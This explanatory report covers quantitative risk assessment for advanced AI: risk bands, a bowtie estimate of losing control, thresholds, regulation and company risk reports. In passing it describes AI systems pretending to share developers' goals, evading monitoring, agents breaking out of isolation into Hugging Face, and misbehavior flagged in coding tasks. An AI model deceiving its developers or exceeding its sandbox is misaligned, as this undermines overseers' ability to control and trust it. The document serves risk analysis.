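Some researchers avoid precise probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors place each risk in broad bands for likelihood and severity, each of which may span an order of magnitude. They argue that new kinds of AI accident have no failure records from which to derive a point estimate.

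Their framework also puts more effort into finding scenarios than SaferAI's does. Assessors work through a list of the system's abilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they imagine the highest level plausible for that system, with everything else unchanged, and consider what harm becomes possible. They trace paths forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm to the system. They also look separately for harm from things the AI does badly and from things it does well, since ordinary tests mostly catch the first kind.

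The framework suggests estimating the likelihood of a harmful scenario by multiplying the chance that a dangerous ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If each falls in a band from 1 to 10 percent, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range is discouragingly wide, but it follows from the uncertainty in the inputs. A safeguard that halves a risk may leave it in the same band, so an assessor comparing two good safeguards would need finer estimates.

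### A 12.8 percent chance of losing control

Scenario models can also produce very precise estimates for questions about which almost nothing is known. A June 2026 preprint estimates a 12.8 percent chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent.

It uses a bowtie diagram, which joins a fault tree to an event tree. Six threats on the left lead to loss of control in the middle, and six kinds of consequence follow on the right, with barriers along every path. For instance, the preprint gives a 20 percent chance that an AI pretends to share its developers' goals. Three barriers might stop it: training it to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment methods that keep working as it becomes more capable. With failure probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, the path contributes

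0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 2.7 percent.

The six paths add up to 12.4 percent. The simulation then replaces each of the 23 inputs with a range, draws a value independently from each range, and repeats this 1,000 times. High draws for some inputs mostly cancel low draws for others, so the total varies little. Adding more threats and barriers of the same kind would narrow the interval further relative to the total, without adding any knowledge about AI.

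The published inputs allow other assumptions:

| How the inputs vary | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| All independently (the preprint's 90% interval) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| Only the six threats, all at their lowest or highest values | 8.2% to 17.9% |
| All inputs too high or too low together (90% interval) | about 6% to 24% |
| All inputs at their lowest or highest values | about 4% to 30% |

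The second row, from the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, already extends well beyond the main interval. The third row seems closer to a fair reading of the inputs than the first. If alignment turns out to be harder than expected, several threats become more likely and several barriers weaken at the same time. The same alignment methods appear as a barrier on three paths, but the simulation draws their chance of failure separately for each, so in a single run they can work well against one threat and badly against another.

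All four rows rely on the input ranges, which are doubtful. The range for every preventive barrier extends exactly 0.1 on either side of its middle value. According to the notes to the table, the numbers often appear in no source and were inferred from general remarks. One source cited in the preprint puts the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The sources are too uncertain to justify an interval three percentage points wide.

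The preprint also cites its result's agreement with surveys of experts as reassuring. But some agreement was to be expected, because many of its inputs came from the same surveys and from writers who had already estimated the overall danger.

Its reassuring result about consequences appears to be a mistake. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control is lost, and concludes that the barriers on the right would usually limit the damage. But its formula multiplies every consequence by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control. Without that factor the score would be about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can all happen at once. The low score therefore mostly reflects the estimate that loss of control is unlikely, and is very weak evidence about what would happen afterward.

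Readers can find these problems because the preprint includes its inputs and formulas. An expert's estimate of 13 percent, given without any reasoning, would have been much harder to check.

### Asking about the steps or about the outcome

In an online discussion of SaferAI's method, one critic suggested skipping the steps and instead describing a new model to cybersecurity experts in detail, then asking how much yearly damage they expect. The critic thought this would give better estimates because experts would allow for effects that multiplying the step estimates leaves out. If an attack became very profitable, many more people would try it. If losses mounted, companies would spend more on defense and governments might intervene. These effects could change the result far more than refining the estimate for any single step.

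SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. They cited a standard textbook, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that splitting up a question improves the answers. They acknowledged that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model, and they were unsure whether the improvement would remain after the separate answers had gone through a simplified model. They also argued that a single figure for total damage would not show where the risk comes from.

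The critic did not see easier agreement as an advantage. If experts agree on every step but disagree on the total, the critic argued, they disagree with the model, and using the organizers' model for everyone hides that disagreement. SaferAI replied that people asked only about the total may each be imagining a different attack.

The critic seems to have the better case on accuracy. Murray and colleagues themselves note that a detailed model will leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. But experts who estimate directly may also forget those routes, and nobody would be able to tell. SaferAI would like to use both approaches but has not yet had the resources. The two approaches could be compared without waiting for a catastrophe. Two groups of experts could forecast next year's ransomware losses, one directly and one step by step, and the year's records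 would show which group came closer.

### Missing scenarios and missing outcomes

SaferAI's nine scenarios cover a small but unknown share of all cybercrime. Engineers who build such models often add a "leak" term to allow for routes to the outcome they haven't thought of, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. Its choice of scenarios also favors attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues defend this choice for a forecast of about 12 months. New kinds of attack could matter more over a longer period.

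Jackson and colleagues suggest in their workshop report that many current methods may therefore produce lower bounds on risk. That seems right for the total across all scenarios, if the estimate for each one is sound. It isn't safe to assume for a single scenario, because assuming unrestricted access and passive defenders makes the estimate too high, and a model with errors in both directions gives neither a lower nor an upper bound.

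The errors would matter less if assessors could correct them using real outcomes, as the developers of deployment simulation did with real conversations. There is no such record for catastrophes, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the purpose of risk assessment is to prevent one. Even data on ordinary cybercrime are hard to use, because victims hide attacks, criminals don't report failed attempts, and incident databases seldom record whether AI played a part. Attackers' tools also change every few months, so it is hard to tell which model caused a rise in losses.

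Parts of a model are easier to check. In an uplift study, researchers give only some participants an AI model and compare how many in each group complete a task. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions for such studies before anyone sees the results. According to one of their models, each ransomware group will also carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal data once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't appear, that part of the model is probably wrong.

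Until such results arrive, assessors can at least test how stable a model is by changing each input within its plausible range and checking whether the conclusion holds. Jackson and colleagues report that small changes in assumptions sometimes cause large changes in the result. But stability is a weak test. The 12.8 percent estimate would pass it fairly well if the assessor changed one group of barriers at a time, because no group moved the result by much more than a tenth.

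### Ranking safeguards without trusting the total

Defenders of scenario models mostly argue that writing down every assumption lets people see exactly where they disagree, and that a model can identify the best safeguard even if its estimate of the overall loss is poor.

The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose one safeguard halves an attacker's chance of getting into a network, and another reduces the loss per attack by 20 percent. The first leaves 50 percent of the expected loss and the second leaves 80 percent. These percentages are the same for 50 attackers or 5,000, because the expected loss scales with the number of attackers under either safeguard. An assessor could therefore misjudge that number by a factor of a hundred and still choose the better safeguard.

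The assessor needs a fair idea of what each safeguard achieves, and the ranking can change if attackers switch to a route that the model leaves out. The ranking may also depend on which AI the attackers use. In SaferAI's model of ransomware against small companies, attackers without AI failed more often at gaining higher privileges on a machine than at moving to other machines. With the AI of late 2025, they failed more often at moving to other machines. If the experts' estimates are right, a company that wanted to strengthen the step where attackers already struggle most would have to revise its plans.

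The workshop report supports this use of the models with some conditions. Jackson and colleagues think agreement between models on how the options rank may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. They expect the field to need many models with different structures, much as weather forecasters combine several forecasts. Agreement counts for more if the models rest on different assumptions. SaferAI's nine models share two tests and one basic structure, and eight of them share a single AI estimator, so a pattern that appears in all nine could easily be an artifact of what they share.

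Developers of all three methods (SaferAI's, the threshold networks and the risk bands) helped write the report, so it is not an independent assessment. It openly acknowledges the methods' weaknesses, including that modelers usually assume independence and can rarely justify it. But it gives no example of anyone checking an AI risk model's ranking against events. The best precedent is still the Reactor Safety Study, whose warnings about small leaks and human error held up better than its probabilities did.

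Jackson and colleagues also propose keeping a list of each model's assumptions, with the evidence for each assumption and the level of confidence in it. An assessor would revise the model whenever an assumption stopped being true, such as when a more capable AI came out or criminals adopted a new method. SaferAI's "current" estimates, for example, are based on test scores as of October 2025.

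## Comparing an estimate with a risk threshold

Even with an estimate of how often an AI system will cause harm, someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable before a company can judge whether to release it. Chemical companies and aviation regulators set that limit in advance as a number, such as one rupture in 100,000 years. AI companies have mostly listed abilities that would make a model dangerous instead.

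### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as "no more than a 0.1 percent chance a year that the model helps someone kill 1,000 people". A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as guiding a science graduate through making a biological weapon. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold has to add safeguards or withhold the model.

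Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that risk thresholds are better in principle because they limit the harm itself. A dangerous ability may do little damage if few criminals can get access to the model or if society is well prepared. Risk thresholds also let a company hold the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. A company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

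The main argument against relying on risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably, while tests of what a model can do are much less uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Suppose a company will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a major attack on a power grid. Its risk model estimates an increase of 0.02 points from an AI that solves 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, 0.08 points at 60 percent and 0.3 points at 80 percent. The company would set its capability threshold at about 60 percent and then only need to run the hacking test. The test is easy to repeat, but the threshold depends on the accuracy of the risk model. If the true increases are ten times larger, even an AI that solves 40 percent of the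 tasks exceeds the limit.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Shortly afterward, companies still did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies and found that five had published safety frameworks, but their thresholds were rarely quantitative. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called on Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". It asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds tied to levels of risk.

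Methods for estimating risk have also developed since 2024, and SaferAI's scenario models could supply the middle step that Koessler and colleagues describe. The first step, stating how much risk is too much, is missing.

### What laws and companies require

None of the main laws or company policies sets a maximum probability of harm. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those who sign must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and define in advance the levels at which a risk becomes unacceptable. But they may give the estimate as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". They also define the levels mainly by what the model can do.

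California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition sets numbers for severity but not for probability, so "foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it sets no limit on probability either. Both laws resemble company policies, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for all three laws.

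OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise quantifies only the severity of harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When a model reaches a "high" or "critical" capability threshold, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this standard as stronger and clearer than before. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards mostly give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could enable severe harm, but it gives no probabilities.

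Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its first policy, in 2023, tied each capability level to safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has capability thresholds. Past each one, a developer should make a "strong argument" that, for example, its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. But Anthropic now presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't promise to follow it alone, because if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

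Capability thresholds can be numerical too. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress (two years' worth in one year) that plausibly comes from automation. An outsider could check at least part of that. But the doubling measures speed, and the policy doesn't convert it into a chance of harm.

Companies have also revised thresholds as their models approached them. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May, Anthropic (2026) had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat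 model of concern".

These changes may be improvements, since people wrote the old thresholds before they knew what the models would be like. But they weaken the main benefit of deciding in advance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to find a way around any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to be cautious with an obviously risky model even if it stays just below one. If he is right, public safety depends more on the companies' judgment than on their thresholds.

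### Working backward from a limit

A numerical limit would make clear how much a developer has to prove. Suppose a regulator allows 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year, or one in 10,000 years, from a service that takes 10¹² actions a year. Suppose also that each bad action has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe. All three numbers are illustrative. If p is the chance that an action is bad, then

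10¹² × p × 10⁻⁶ ≤ 10⁻⁴, so p ≤ 10⁻¹⁰.

The service may therefore take no more than 100 bad actions a year on average. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit requires 3 × 10¹⁰ independent trials without a bad action, by the rule of three.

The service takes 30 billion actions every 11 days, so the developer could collect enough of them quickly, but somebody has to check them all. At a tenth of a cent each, this would cost $30 million. An automated grader with one false alarm per 100,000 actions would raise 300,000 false alarms, and people would have to clear every one before the developer could call the record clean. If the actions come from real use, the public is exposed to the risk while the developer collects the evidence. If they come from a test, the developer needs billions of tasks that are different enough to count as separate trials.

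The answer also changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| One changed assumption | Highest allowed failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion |
| One bad action in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe | 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion |
| One bad action in a billion leads to a catastrophe | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| An independent safeguard stops 99 percent of bad actions | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
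| Ten such services share the limit | 10⁻¹¹ | 300 billion |

The chance that a bad action leads to a catastrophe matters as much as the failure rate, and nobody has data on it. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 63 of every 100,000. If each task took 100 actions, a service with 10¹² actions a year would have about 6.3 million such cases. It would meet the limit only if each case had less than one chance in 63 billion of causing a catastrophe. That may well be true, since most of these cases probably could not cause one. But the developer would be relying on an argument about consequences, which its tests of misbehavior can't confirm.

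The limit of 10⁻⁴ is also high compared with limits in other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹, depending on the industry and country. The Dutch nuclear industry uses a limit of 10⁻⁵ / N² a year for an accident that kills 10 × N people, so an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 10,000 times less likely. For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is 10⁻⁹. Under that limit, the service in the example would need a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁵, and demonstrating that rate would take 3,000 years of its own actions.

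A limit also has to specify which accidents it covers. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. If an AI regulator allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for each scenario, a developer with 20 scenarios could have a total risk of 1 in 500 a year and still comply.

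### When the analysis itself is wrong

Even a developer that had met such a limit on paper would have to allow for a mistake in its analysis. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

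Suppose an analysis puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹ a year. There is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in 1,000. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Almost all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer spent a year refining its estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², the total would hardly change, but if it halved the chance of a flaw, the total would fall by half.

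A risk estimate can be flawed in its underlying theory, its model of the particular case or its arithmetic. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

A 1 percent chance of a flaw seems low for analyses of AI risk. The researchers who ran OpenAI's deployment simulation found two mistakes in their own comparison figures, and the preprint that gave a 12.8 percent chance of losing control apparently misinterprets its own severity score. Both groups published enough detail for others to check their work, but many company analyses contain redactions.

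A sound analysis of a safeguard can also give the wrong estimate if the company does not keep the safeguard running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had run those chats without the filters for eleven months. Suppose an analyst had tested the filters thoroughly and given them a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. The correct value for these chats was 1, so the estimate would have been too low by a factor of 100.

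The argument also has a weakness, because someone has to estimate the risk that remains if the analysis is flawed. That risk may still be low, since a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is bad. In the example, the answer of 10⁻⁵ depends entirely on the figure of one in 1,000, which is no easier to justify than the original estimate.

A regulator can still use the formula to ask what the risk would be if the developer's main analysis were flawed. To keep the yearly risk below 10⁻⁴ when the chance of a flaw is 1 percent, the developer needs a separate reason to believe that the yearly risk would be under 1 percent even if that analysis were worthless. That reason could come from a second analysis that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, or from limits on what the system can access.

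### Which number to compare

An uncertain estimate can pass or fail depending on the rule that a regulator uses to compare it with the limit. Suppose an assessor's middle estimate is 10⁻⁵ catastrophes a year, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that it is correct to within a factor of 30 in either direction. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then:

| Figure | Catastrophes per year | Under a limit of 10⁻⁴? |
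|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes, by a factor of 10 |
| Mean | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes, barely |
| 95% upper bound | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | No |

The middle estimate is the worst choice because it ignores how bad things could be if the assessor is wrong. The mean accounts for the whole range and is the right figure for minimizing the expected number of catastrophes. But in this example, the true frequency still has a 13 percent chance of exceeding the limit.

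Using an upper bound is safer, and it rewards developers for collecting data, because the bound falls as a system becomes better understood. But the bound for a new kind of system nearly always exceeds the threshold at first, even if the system is harmless. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is worse and harder to reverse, which favors using the upper bound for catastrophes.

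Both rules reward an assessor for claiming to know more than they do. If the assessor in the example had claimed to be correct to within a factor of five, the mean would fall to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the upper bound to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The system would then pass every test, although nothing about it had changed. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. One of their remedies is to have separate people estimate each step of an attack, so that no one can steer the total. But someone who sees only one step can't allow for causes that affect several steps at once.

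Risk bands replace the single limit with two. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ a year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would cut the frequency of a $10 billion accident from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, saving $400,000 a year on average. A regulator might well still require it, because a cost 2.5 times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

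Bands keep up the pressure to improve after a system has met the upper limit, though critics find the principle vague and think it can stifle innovation. Bands don't solve the problem of very uncertain estimates. With the same two limits, the example's range of 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ overlaps all three bands.

Regulators could also look at how much a system adds to existing risk. This suits crimes such as fraud, which would happen without AI, and comparisons are usually easier to defend than estimates of total risk. But the increase should be stated as an absolute amount, not a percentage. As Koessler and colleagues put it, 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks.

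The baseline needs just as much care. If ten companies each add 10 percent to the risk that the others have already created, each can call its own contribution small, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Anthropic's policy allows it to justify a decision partly by the risks that other developers pose anyway. It must then publish its reasoning and, if the argument plays a major role, get approval from its board and from the trust that oversees the company. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These conditions help, but they don't stop several companies from making the same argument about one another.

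The strictest rule bans a use unless the developer can show, without relying on a frequency estimate, that it is safe. Nobody has to defend a figure like 10⁻¹⁰, but society may lose the benefits of systems that are safe but can't be shown to be. A ban seems excessive for harms that a company can detect and repair, such as deleted files with good backups, and an upper bound on their frequency based on real data would be enough. For a catastrophe, an upper bound low enough to be useful usually can't be established, so the case for requiring another kind of evidence is much stronger.

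### Guarantees in place of probabilities

Other industries also require deterministic guarantees, which are demonstrations that a particular event can't happen under stated conditions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine these guarantees with probabilities. Nuclear engineers, for instance, have to show that a plant would withstand certain accidents, however unlikely those accidents are.

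Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to do the same. Developers would model the risks of their systems, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits society had chosen in advance. For the most severe harms, developers would also have to provide guarantees.

An obvious objection is that nobody can provide such guarantees for today's most capable models. Engineers design an aircraft part by part and know what each part is for. AI developers instead adjust billions of internal numbers until a model performs well, and they have no design that explains why it behaves as it does. Touzet and colleagues accept this and call for research into systems that can be proven safe. Until that research succeeds, requiring guarantees about the model itself would effectively ban today's most capable models.

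Guarantees about a model's surroundings are more practical. An agent can't email a confidential file from a computer that has no connection to any other machine, however it behaves, and database permissions can rule out some deletions. For such narrow events, the developer doesn't need to know the model's failure rate. In the backward calculation, such a guarantee reduces the number of ways a bad action can become a catastrophe.

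But a guarantee applies only while its conditions hold. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic meant to keep its cybersecurity tests off the internet, but both setups had gaps. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's tests had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times before a review found the problem. So the risk estimate should include the chance of a misconfiguration, which engineers at least know how to measure and reduce, as well as the chance of a flawed analysis.

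This approach doesn't work for some of the worst harms. A developer can't cut a public chatbot off from its users, and nobody has defined "helping to make a weapon" precisely enough to prove that a model will never do it.

### False precision and vague words

Anthropic's Risk Reports show what happens when a company analyzes risk carefully but gives the answer in words. The company's website describes them as reports that Anthropic will use to "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The August 2026 report divides the risk from misalignment into several kinds and treats each as a product:

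risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online guide to the report, the values in this formula are words. For misalignment Anthropic already knows about, the probability is "high", the harm is "low" and the share that safeguards fail to prevent is "low". For unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, the probability is "very low", the unprevented share is "somewhat low" and the harm has no rating.

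Words like "low" and "high" can't be multiplied, and readers who substitute their own numbers will get very different answers. For the known kind, if "high" is treated as 1, a reader who thinks "low" means one in ten gets 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent of a full catastrophe. A reader who thinks it means one in 1,000 gets one millionth of a full catastrophe. Their results differ by a factor of 10,000 even though they agree on the wording of the analysis.

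Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment "very low". In April the rating was "very low, but higher than" that for earlier models, and in August it was "low". The risk could have doubled over those six months or risen a hundredfold. In a later safety report, Anthropic attributed the August change to its greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. A numerical range would have made that clear, because Anthropic could have raised the upper end without moving the middle.

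Vague words also make disagreement hard to measure. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's analyses from early 2026. On sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak and based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. On automated research, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support a rating of "very low". A reader can't tell whether METR would have rated that risk twice as high as Anthropic did or a thousand times higher.

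If a company publishes its risk calculation, outsiders can find a favorable assumption, change it and see whether the system still passes. The argument for using words instead is that a number can mislead more than an adjective does. The Reactor Safety Study's precise comparisons impressed the public until reviewers examined the error bounds. A company that knows the limit is 10⁻⁴ can also choose favorable assumptions until the calculation gives 9 × 10⁻⁵, and Koessler and colleagues worry that the uncertainty in such estimates makes this easy to do plausibly. But a company can choose the word "low" in the same way with even less work.

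An AI developer could combine words and numbers, as Britain's government does in its National Risk Register, which sorts threats from pandemics to cyberattacks into standard categories of likelihood and impact. The developer could define "low" as between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, and "very low" as anything below that. With bands this wide, the company would not be claiming much precision, but it would still be committing to a numerical range. METR could then have replied, for example, that the evidence supported only the claim that the risk was below one in 100.
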